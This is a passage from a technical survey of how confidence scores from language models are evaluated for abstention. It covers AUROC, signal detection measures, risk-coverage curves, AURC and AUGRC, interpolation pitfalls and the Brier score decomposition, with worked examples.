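The size of this effect is uncertain because the automatic grader missed about 30% of correct answers. In a later study with better labels, Cacioli used a related measure over a narrower range of temperatures. The measure hardly changed for three of four models but rose markedly for base Llama 3 as accuracy fell. So the effect can occur in real models, though perhaps not in most. AUROCs from different models, or from different prompts to one model, should therefore be reported with their accuracies.

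### Broken replies

Some channels infer confidence from the wording of a reply and give low scores to hedges such as "I'm not sure". An empty reply, or one that rambles without reaching an answer, may also get a low score because it contains no confident statement. That low score inflates AUROC in the same way as entering a 0 for a missing score.

Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and 10 of the wrong ones are broken replies with the lowest possible score. If AUROC on the readable replies is 0.55, the overall AUROC is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.66. More than two thirds of the channel's apparent advantage over chance comes from broken replies that a simple format check would catch. The problem especially affects small models that often fail to follow the format. A researcher can detect it by computing AUROC with and without the broken replies.

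### What signal detection theory adds

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates sensitivity from bias. Applied to abstention, sensitivity is how far the scores of right answers lie above those of wrong ones, and bias is how readily the system accepts an answer. Let H be the share of right answers that it accepts, F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

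sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

With the token threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, the hit rate H is 0.75 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.125, so d′ is 1.82 and c is 0.24. A positive c means the threshold is cautious. AUROC measures only sensitivity, so two systems can have the same AUROC even if one accepts nearly every answer and the other accepts very few. Moving a threshold can fix that difference without improving the confidence score itself.

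The theory also distinguishes skill at a task from skill at judging one's own answers. In a two-choice task, d′ can measure how well a model tells the two kinds of item apart. Its confidence ratings give meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′, called the M-ratio, measures how efficiently the ratings use the information available from the task. A value of 1 means that they use all of it.

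Servajean and Servajean argue that AUROC partly reflects how easy the task is. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, with at least 10,000 trials for each model and task. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with task sensitivity. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on a sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio. Across models on the same task, however, AUROC closely followed the M-ratio.

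This correction is unnecessary when comparing two channels on the same answers. Both channels have the same d′, so dividing each meta-d′ by it does not change which channel ranks higher. For abstention, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than efficiency, even if an easy task contributed to that separation.

The M-ratio is also poorly suited to open-ended questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli explains that d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, and a model that writes a free-text answer makes no such choice. If a researcher instead treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives and confidence as the response, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Any remaining variation reflects the shapes of the two score distributions. Cacioli used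 this ratio in an earlier version of the study and later withdrew it.

Dai and Wang also compute both quantities from confidence and correctness, at different thresholds. Their finding that a scale from 0 to 20 gives a better M-ratio than one from 0 to 100 is open to this objection. However, they found the same advantage in meta-d′ itself, which does not depend on the ratio.

Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with an information ratio, which is the information that confidence carries about correctness divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. In the running example, it is 0.30 for token confidence and 0.03 for verbalized confidence. The ratio doesn't require a two-choice task, but it ignores direction, so a channel that gave its highest scores to wrong answers would score just as well. Small samples inflate the ratio, so Cacioli subtracts the value obtained after shuffling the scores.

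The study applied this measure to token confidence in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results on TriviaQA at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Information ratio | AUROC | AUROC with the earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.478 | 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.584 | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.831 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.560 | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.855 |
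| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.627 | 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.747 |

AUROC and the information ratio ranked the models in the same order on both TriviaQA and a second dataset, but correcting the labels changed the ranking. The original grader often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, which affected Mistral most. Accepting these answers raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its AUROC from first place to third. Under the original labels, less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence, but correcting the labels weakened this pattern on TriviaQA and eliminated it on the second dataset. The new grader still rejects some correct answers, so small differences in the table may change with better grading.

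Signal detection theory also describes the shape of the ROC curve, which AUROC reduces to one number. In Cacioli's data, the scores of right answers were more spread out than those of wrong answers for Mistral, and less spread out for base Llama 3. Such differences affect where along the curve a channel does well. Suppose channel X gives half of the right answers a top score and every other answer the same lower score, while channel Y gives half of the wrong answers a bottom score and every other answer the same higher score. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. A system using X can answer some questions without making any errors, while a system using Y can remove half of its errors without losing any right answers.

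## Measuring abstention with risk-coverage curves

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a system that abstains uses only one. Whoever sets that threshold needs to know what fraction of questions the system will still answer (coverage) and what fraction of those answers will be wrong (risk). A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off and defined it in general terms, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks.

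### Drawing the curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, one distinct score at a time. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers at a given threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Their product is the generalized risk, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

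In the running example, each channel has two distinct scores and therefore two stops.

| Channel | Lowest score accepted | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Verbalized | 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Token | 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Token | 0.90 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

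The curves meet at full coverage because both channels score the same answers. At 50% coverage, the error rate is 30% for verbalized confidence and 10% for token confidence.

No threshold gives 75% coverage in this example. But El-Yaniv and Wiener allow random abstention, so a system could answer the upper ten questions and five of the lower ten chosen at random. With token confidence, the expected number of errors in 15 answers is 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5, a selective risk of 30%. With verbalized confidence, it is 5.5, or 37%. Interpolating linearly between the two token-confidence points gives 25% at this coverage, which is too low.

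On real data, the curve's shape can differ greatly between models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the curve was flat, so abstaining did not improve accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on the most confident 30% and 11.3% on the most confident 10%. Abstaining below a confidence threshold would therefore keep most of that model's errors and discard mostly right answers.

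The low-coverage end of any curve is computed from few answers. With 200 questions, 5% coverage means ten answers, and one error changes the selective risk by ten percentage points.

### What an error costs

The best place to stop on the curve depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Chi-Keung Chow worked this out for pattern recognition, in a paper of 1957 on reading characters and then in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when

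p ≥ 1 − d.

If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. The average cost per question at any point on the curve is

cost = generalized risk + d × (1 − coverage).

With d = 0.2 and 50% coverage, token confidence gives an average loss per question of 0.05 from errors plus 0.10 from abstentions, or 0.15. Verbalized confidence gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 from abstaining on everything. Under Chow's rule, the model should also abstain on everything when using verbalized confidence, since neither group of verbalized answers is 80% accurate.

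The rule requires the true probability that an answer is correct. It would accept all twenty answers if applied to the raw token scores, resulting in a loss of 0.40.

Often nobody can put a number on d. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine setting the costs for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They prefer to fix a tolerable error rate and then answer as many questions as possible. Their algorithm searches for a threshold on labelled data and bounds the true error rate with a chosen probability. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while still covering almost 60% of the images. (A prediction counted as right there if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses.)

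### Comparing channels at one point

An operator can seek the lowest risk at a required coverage or the highest coverage within a risk limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) states both problems, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for each. In the running example, with a risk limit of 20%, the model can answer half the questions using token confidence and none using verbalized confidence.

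Error at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed error are both easy to explain to someone who has to run the system, but they can give very different impressions of the same two curves. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with a second step in which the same model checks its answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the check lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, and raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%.

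Coverage at a fixed risk can jump like this because, when a curve runs close to the risk limit, a slightly different limit or a few different labels can move the crossing point a long way. Risk at a fixed coverage is steadier, though it still depends on the coverage chosen and on how the researcher computes the scores. On TruthfulQA at 80% coverage, the same check had a lower error rate (39.5%) than the average log-probability (44.4%) but a higher one than the summed log-probability (37.5%).

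Some models are trained to abstain and have no threshold to adjust, so each gives a single point instead of a curve. To compare such a model with a confidence score, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the score's threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. Otherwise, the system that answers fewer questions would usually seem more reliable.

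### The area under the curve

Researchers who do not know where a system will operate usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC. It is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1, and lower is better. If lots decide between tied answers, AURC in the running example is 0.192 for token confidence and 0.331 for verbalized confidence. (These are areas under the continuous curve, as if the 20 answers stood for a very large set in the same proportions. A sum over 20 answers gives slightly higher values.)

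AURC depends heavily on accuracy. Random scores leave the error rate the same at every coverage, so their AURC is simply the model's error rate r. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the system has to accept wrong answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives this minimum as approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r),

and subtracts it from AURC to obtain the excess AURC. With r = 0.4 the minimum is 0.094, so the excess is 0.099 for token confidence and 0.237 for verbalized confidence.

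The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does not. A model that is right 90% of the time and has random confidence scores gets an excess AURC of 0.095. Token confidence in the running example gets a slightly worse 0.099, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones rather well. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) corrects this by dividing the excess AURC by that of a random score. The normalized AURC is then 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy.

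These corrections are unnecessary when comparing two channels that score the same answers. Both channels have the same minimum and random AURC, so AURC, excess AURC and normalized AURC always rank them in the same order.

### Generalized risk and the case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for a different reason. Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, which is what a patient needs to know when the system has accepted their diagnosis. They argue that averaging it over thresholds, as AURC does, gives far too much weight to confident errors.

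The weight comes from the denominator. An error at the very top of the ranking counts at every coverage, including the lowest ones, where the system has accepted only a handful of answers. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong answer in first place adds about 0.0075 to AURC, and one in the middle adds about 0.0007. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the general formula. If a share G of answers has confidence no higher than a given answer's, AURC gives an error on that answer the weight

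−ln(1 − G).

The weight is 0.69 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it grows without limit.

Traub and colleagues propose to average generalized risk instead, which gives the area called AUGRC. The weight of an error is then just G, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the median, where AURC counts it almost seven times as much. AUGRC also has an exact relation to AUROC and accuracy (acc):

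AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

For token confidence, this is 0.1875 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.125. For verbalized confidence, it is 0.396 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.175. Computing the areas directly gives the same values. For example, token confidence has a generalized risk of 0 at zero coverage, 0.05 at 50% and 0.40 at 100%, and the area under straight lines through those points is 0.0125 + 0.1125 = 0.125. Straight lines are exact here because accepting tied answers in random order adds errors at a constant rate.

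AUGRC is also the probability that a randomly drawn answer is wrong and passes a threshold set by the confidence of a second randomly drawn answer. Ties pass half the time.

The table lists the summaries for the running example, with ties broken at random when computing the areas. The last two columns show the values for a perfect and a random ranking of the same 20 answers.

| Summary | Verbalized | Token | Perfect | Random |
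|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 50% coverage | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AURC | 0.331 | 0.192 | 0.094 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC | 0.237 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.200 |

The identity implies that AUGRC ranks channels exactly as AUROC does on a fixed set of answers, because accuracy is then constant. Reporting both therefore adds nothing to the ranking. AUGRC tells more than AUROC when the answers differ, as they do in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, which uses it to compare models after different kinds of training. But in that setting it mixes a model's accuracy with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time has an AUGRC of 0.05 even with random confidence scores, far better than the 0.125 of token confidence in the example.

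Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets to see how much the choice of area matters in practice. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times, so noise in the test data probably doesn't explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another despite having lower accuracy and lower AUROC. The method with the worse AURC made 446 errors, but only four of them produced the peaks in its selective risk up to about 27% coverage. For both methods, the most confident errors were on images whose labels were ambiguous or wrong.

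When free text is graded automatically, a grading mistake on a highly confident answer can distort AURC much more than AUGRC. If a grader wrongly rejects the most confident of 1,000 correct answers, AURC rises by 0.0075 and AUGRC by 0.001. A few such mistakes could decide a close comparison by AURC.

### What equal areas hide

Traub and colleagues also consider it a defect that AURC can be better for one of two rankings with the same accuracy and AUROC. This criticism is less convincing because it assumes that AUROC captures everything worth knowing about a ranking. Channels X and Y from the discussion of signal detection theory are a counterexample. They have the same AUROC on 10 right and 10 wrong answers, but X puts five right answers at the top and Y puts five wrong ones at the bottom. Each gives the other fifteen the same score.

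Both have an AUROC of 0.75, so by the identity both have an AUGRC of 0.1875. Their selective risks, again with ties broken at random, are quite different.

| Coverage | Channel X | Channel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 44% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

X is the better choice for an operator who can accept 25% coverage but no errors. If the operator must answer three quarters of the questions, Y is better because it makes 5 errors in 15 answers, compared with about 6.7 for X.

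AURC ranks X first, at about 0.269 against 0.356, because the curves differ by as much as 33 percentage points below 50% coverage and by at most 11 above it. The weight AURC puts on confident errors, which Traub and colleagues consider a flaw, makes it reflect a real difference here that AUGRC does not. The same weight also makes AURC rank the wrong channel first for the second operator.

Whether the emphasis is useful therefore depends on the coverage at which the system will run. It suits a system that answers only when it is nearly certain and passes everything else to a person, but not one that should answer most questions and catch the worst errors. When the coverage is known, the risk at that coverage is a better guide than either area. When it is not, showing the curve itself (or a short table like the one above) takes little space.

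Estimating the error rate at the top of a ranking also takes a lot of data. Channel X made no errors in its five most confident answers, but by the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, its true error rate on such answers could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

Differences of this kind also occur with language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares two versions of a token-probability score on ten test sets. The differences in AUROC were small, and some favored each version. The newer version had a better normalized AURC on seven sets, tied on two and was worse by 0.01 on one. It probably mainly improved the ranking among the most confident answers, which AURC weights most heavily.

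In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a system makes doubtful claims in long texts vaguer instead of withholding them. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, log-probability scores left a relatively high risk even when the system kept only the highest-scoring claims. Verbalized confidence had a lower AURC. A researcher who looked only at high coverage could have missed much of the gap between the two.

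### When stated confidence has few values

A threshold can only separate answers with different scores, so a channel with few distinct scores offers few thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues, for example, asked Qwen3-32B to classify the 872 movie reviews of the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight distinct values and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. An operator who wanted at least 98% would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of answers and gave an accuracy of 98.7%.

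The gaps also make the area ambiguous, because it depends on how the curve is drawn between points. Merdjanovska and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, which is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed, and measure the area under it, where higher is better. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything.

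The running example shows how much this matters. The table adds a channel that gives every answer the same score and a column for a system that breaks ties at random.

| Channel | Linear | Ties decided by lot | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.750 | 0.669 | 0.650 |
| Token | 0.850 | 0.808 | 0.750 |
| One score for every answer | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Linear interpolation ranks the constant score above verbalized confidence, although the constant score contains no information. Its curve has only one real point, an accuracy of 0.6 with nothing rejected. The straight line from there to an accuracy of 1, the conventional value when everything is rejected, passes through accuracies that no system could reach with a constant score.

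Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same distortion in real results. They compared five ways of getting confidence from Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, covering movie reviews, product searches and question topics. Consistency sampling asks the same question four times and uses the share of replies that agree as the confidence. The figures are averages over the datasets.

| Method | AUROC | Linear area | Stepwise area | Answers with one of the five commonest scores |
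|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.573 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Verbalized, one guess | 0.661 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Verbalized, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Verbalized, average of four replies | 0.678 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last when the interpolation changed from linear to stepwise. Four replies allow very few levels of agreement, and all the unanimous answers tie at the top, so much of its linear area probably came from the line to the conventional endpoint. Random scores had a stepwise area of 0.652, roughly the model's accuracy. At that accuracy, a constant score would have a linear area of about 0.83, higher than any of the five methods. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling also fell from first of four methods to last.

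The problem is widespread because of the tools researchers use. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the public code of several earlier studies and found that researchers commonly use a general-purpose function that draws straight lines between points. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning, describes the same method for AURC. Another common formula processes the answers one at a time. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that this formula assumes no scores are tied. If some are, the result depends on how the software sorts the tied answers.

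As Merdjanovska and colleagues say, stepwise interpolation is correct for a system that can only move a threshold. It understates the performance of a system that can also break ties at random, so the middle column of the running example applies there instead. Linear interpolation is wrong for both kinds of system.

The comparison between the two main channels depends on the same choice. Verbalized confidence with one guess scores higher than token confidence on AUROC and linear area but lower on stepwise area (0.713 versus 0.723). AUROC counts a tie as half a win, whereas stepwise area gives no credit for a group of tied answers until the system can reject the whole group. Token confidence's small stepwise lead is also hard to interpret because the channels used different prompts, so their answers may have differed in accuracy, which directly affects the area. The lead reversed when the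 model reasoned before answering, with stepwise areas of 0.739 for verbalized confidence and 0.711 for token confidence.

The paper's remedy is the score described earlier, which weights the stated digits by their token probabilities. On SST-2, it reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Its stepwise area over the four datasets was 0.736, the highest of all the methods. It performed about as well as averaging four replies but needs only one.

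Part of that gain may come from having no ties, since the method barely raised AUROC. In the running example, breaking ties at random raises the area for verbalized confidence from 0.650 to 0.669 without adding any information. A stricter test would compare the method with the plain score plus a tiny random number. The method also approximates the two digits as independent, although the second digit's probabilities depend on the first. It requires token probabilities, so it cannot help with commercial models that return only text, where stated confidence is most needed.

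## Splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and meteorologists have used it since 1950 to judge forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain. Murphy's identity of 1973 splits it exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

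### Deriving the identity

Sort the answers into groups that share a confidence value c. In a group with accuracy a, a share a of the answers is right, and each of these has a squared error of (1 − c)². The rest are wrong and have a squared error of c². The group's average squared error is therefore

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part of a group's Brier score is the squared gap between the group's confidence and its accuracy. The second part remains even when that gap is zero, because a single confidence value can't be close to both 1, the target for right answers, and 0, the target for wrong ones.

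Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the answers. The mean of (c − a)² is the calibration term. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, traces this two-part version to a paper of 1963. To get three parts, compare the groups' accuracies with the overall accuracy, acc. The mean of a is acc, and the mean of (a − acc)² equals the mean of a² minus acc², so

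mean of a(1 − a) = acc − mean of a² = acc(1 − acc) − mean of (a − acc)².

The term acc(1 − acc) is the uncertainty, and the mean of (a − acc)² is the resolution.

The calibration term resembles ECE but squares each gap, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. Uncertainty is the Brier score a channel would get if its confidence in every answer equaled the overall accuracy. It depends only on how many answers are right, so it is the same for two channels that score the same answers. Resolution is zero when every group has the same accuracy and grows as the groups' accuracies become more different.

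Resolution is also the variance of the scores after perfect recalibration, which replaces each group's confidence c with its accuracy a. The new scores have a mean of acc, so their variance is the mean of (a − acc)², which is the resolution.

### Raw and recalibrated scores in the running example

Both channels in the running example have an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The verbalized groups have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, each 0.1 from the overall accuracy, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. The token groups have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away, so resolution is 0.09. The calibration term for token confidence is ½ × 0.09² + ½ × 0.60² = 0.184.

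| Channel | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Token | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.334 | 0.150 |

Verbalized confidence has the better raw Brier score, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Token confidence has nine times the resolution, but its calibration term more than cancels that advantage. Recalibration changes the token confidence values from 0.99 and 0.90 to 0.90 and 0.30, which removes the calibration term and gives token confidence a much better Brier score than verbalized confidence.

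Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast "useful" if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, which means it beats a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. The raw token scores are not useful by this standard, because their Brier score of 0.334 is worse than the constant score's 0.240. Yet a threshold on the same scores leaves only one wrong answer among ten. Siegert's standard suits a forecast that people will read as a probability, not a score that a system will only compare with a threshold.

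Chow's rule makes the difference more precise. Suppose an operator applies it to the confidence scores at face value, and every abstention cost d between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with an error still costing 1. The average cost per question is then

(Brier score + error rate) / 2.

To see why, take one answer with confidence c. The operator withholds it whenever d is below 1 − c. Averaged over all values of d, withholding adds a loss of (1 − c)²/2. If the answer is right, there is no other loss. If it is wrong, the operator also loses 1 whenever the system gives the answer, which happens in a share c of cases, so the average total loss is (1 + c²)/2. Averaging over right and wrong answers gives the formula.

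In the example, the average loss is 0.315 for verbalized confidence, 0.367 for raw token confidence and 0.275 for recalibrated token confidence. Comparing raw Brier scores therefore shows which channel is better for someone who must use the confidence values as they are, while comparing resolution shows which would be better for someone with enough labelled answers to recalibrate both.

### How resolution differs from AUROC

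Like Cacioli's information ratio, resolution doesn't depend on whether higher scores go with higher accuracy. Suppose the token channel's two scores are swapped, so the group with 90% accuracy gets 0.90 and the group with 30% accuracy gets 0.99. The groups' accuracies haven't changed, so resolution is still 0.09, but AUROC falls from 0.8125 to 0.1875. A threshold between the two scores would now keep the less accurate group. Perfect recalibration could fix this by mapping the higher score to the lower accuracy, but few operators would expect to need a decreasing recalibration function. Reporting AUROC alongside resolution reveals the reversal.

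AUROC and resolution can rank two channels differently even when higher scores go with higher accuracy in both. Channel X from the discussion of equal areas gives a top score to half of the right answers and a lower score to everything else. When half of all answers are right, it has an AUROC of 0.75 and a resolution of 0.083. Channel Z splits the same answers into halves with accuracies of 78% and 22%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.78, but its resolution is lower, at 0.078. Resolution squares the difference between each group's accuracy and the average, which gives extra weight to groups far from the average, such as X's top group, where every answer is right.

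Channel Y, which gives a bottom score to half of the wrong answers, has the same resolution and AUROC as X, but the better choice between them depends on the coverage the operator needs. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of people judging images of blood cells, similarly points out that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

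Resolution also cannot exceed acc × (1 − acc), where acc is the model's accuracy. A channel reaches this ceiling if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The ceiling is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. A perfect channel on a dataset where the model is 95% accurate therefore has lower resolution than the imperfect token channel in the example.

Resolution divided by uncertainty has a maximum of 1 for every dataset. This ratio is 0.375 for token confidence and 0.042 for verbalized confidence. Foulley (2021) also divides the terms by uncertainty in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies a similar split to other scores, including the logarithmic score, for which the ratio is the information ratio.

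Scaled resolution still partly depends on accuracy. Suppose the token threshold still accepts 75% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, but the model is now right 90% of the time. AUROC is still 0.8125, but scaled resolution drops from 0.375 to 0.16. It drops because most answers below the threshold are now right, which brings the two groups' accuracies closer together (98% above the threshold and 72% below). A comparison of scaled resolution across datasets therefore needs to include accuracy.

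The names of these terms can also mislead. Hebling Vieira describes another split of the Brier score that groups answers by correctness rather than confidence. Its "discrimination" term depends on the difference between the average confidence of right and wrong answers. Halving every score divides this term by four, so it does not measure discrimination in the sense used here.

### Binning continuous scores

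The identity is exact when each group contains a single confidence value. That is easy to arrange for verbalized confidence, since models state few distinct numbers. Token confidence usually has a different value for almost every answer, so researchers sort the scores into bins and use each bin's average confidence. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. The remainder is

variance of confidence within bins − 2 × covariance of confidence and correctness within bins.

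The covariance is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones in the same bin. Binned resolution does not measure this discrimination.

In the running example, a bin from 0.90 to 1.00 contains all the token scores. Their average is 0.945, so the calibration term is 0.345² = 0.119 and resolution is 0. Adding the uncertainty of 0.240 gives 0.359, but the Brier score is 0.334. Only the remainder of −0.025 reflects the separation between the two groups.

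If a score on a boundary goes into the lower bin instead, 0.90 and 0.99 fall into different bins and resolution is 0.09 again. The boundary rule, which many papers never mention, can therefore determine whether the channel appears to discriminate at all. Round numbers make such cases common. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* computed each term under both boundary rules and averaged the results, because its participants often gave multiples of 5% or 10%. Language models state round numbers too, but giving each distinct value its own group avoids the problem.

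The remainder is often small, but resolution is often small too. Xi and colleagues used ten bins to split the Brier scores of a probe and of verbalized confidence, and found remainders of 0.003 to 0.006 for verbalized confidence. A remainder of that size could matter when comparing channels with resolutions near 0.01.

### Resolution from chance alone

Small samples also inflate resolution. Suppose the scores are random and a researcher sorts N answers into K bins. Every bin has the same true accuracy, but the observed accuracies differ by chance. In a bin of n answers, the observed accuracy has a variance of acc(1 − acc)/n. Weighting this by the bin's share of the answers, n/N, gives acc(1 − acc)/N for each bin. The researcher measures deviations from the observed overall accuracy, not the true one, which removes the equivalent of one bin. The expected resolution is therefore

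(K − 1)/N × acc × (1 − acc).

With 10 bins, 200 answers and 60% accuracy, this is 0.0108. Random scores would appear to have about as much resolution as the verbalized channel in the example. With three occupied bins, the error would be only 0.0024. It therefore tends to favor token confidence, because token scores usually fill more bins than verbalized scores do.

Siegert gives a correction that Ferro and Fricker published in 2012. If a bin of n answers has r right and w wrong, then

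corrected resolution = resolution − (1/N) × Σ rw / (n(n − 1)) + acc(1 − acc)/(N − 1),

where the sum runs over all bins with at least two answers. The same sum, divided by N, also comes off the calibration term, which chance inflates in the same way. If the 20 answers in the example were a real sample, the corrected resolution would be 0.086 for token confidence and −0.003 for verbalized confidence. The verbalized channel's resolution is no larger than chance would produce with so few answers.

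The true resolution can't be negative, but the corrected estimate can be, because the correction works only on average and can overshoot. Siegert tested it by simulating 100 sets of 250 forecasts with a known resolution of 0.0292. On average, the usual estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected one was 0.0003 too low. Both varied from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.008, more than twice the error that the correction removed, so a corrected estimate still needs an uncertainty interval.

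### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, replace fixed bins with isotonic regression, which fits the best function that never decreases as confidence rises. Their approach is called CORP. The algorithm starts with the answers sorted by confidence, with tied answers in one group. Whenever a group has lower accuracy than the group just below it in confidence, the algorithm merges the two. It stops when accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Each answer's recalibrated score is the accuracy of its final group, and the terms are differences between Brier scores:

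- miscalibration = Brier score of the raw scores − Brier score of the recalibrated scores
- discrimination = Brier score of a constant equal to the overall accuracy − Brier score of the recalibrated scores

The constant's Brier score is the uncertainty, so the three terms add up exactly for any number of distinct scores. In both channels of the running example, answers with the higher score are more accurate, so CORP gives the same values as before, 0.01 and 0.09. If the token channel's two scores are swapped, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives every answer 0.6, so CORP's discrimination is zero. Murphy's resolution would still count the separation between the groups, even though it is in the wrong direction.

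The recalibration here is only diagnostic. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that CORP fits the recalibration function on the same data it evaluates, whereas a function intended for use needs a test on separate data. Using the same answers for both steps can also make discrimination look better than it is, because the algorithm sets the group boundaries to fit that sample.

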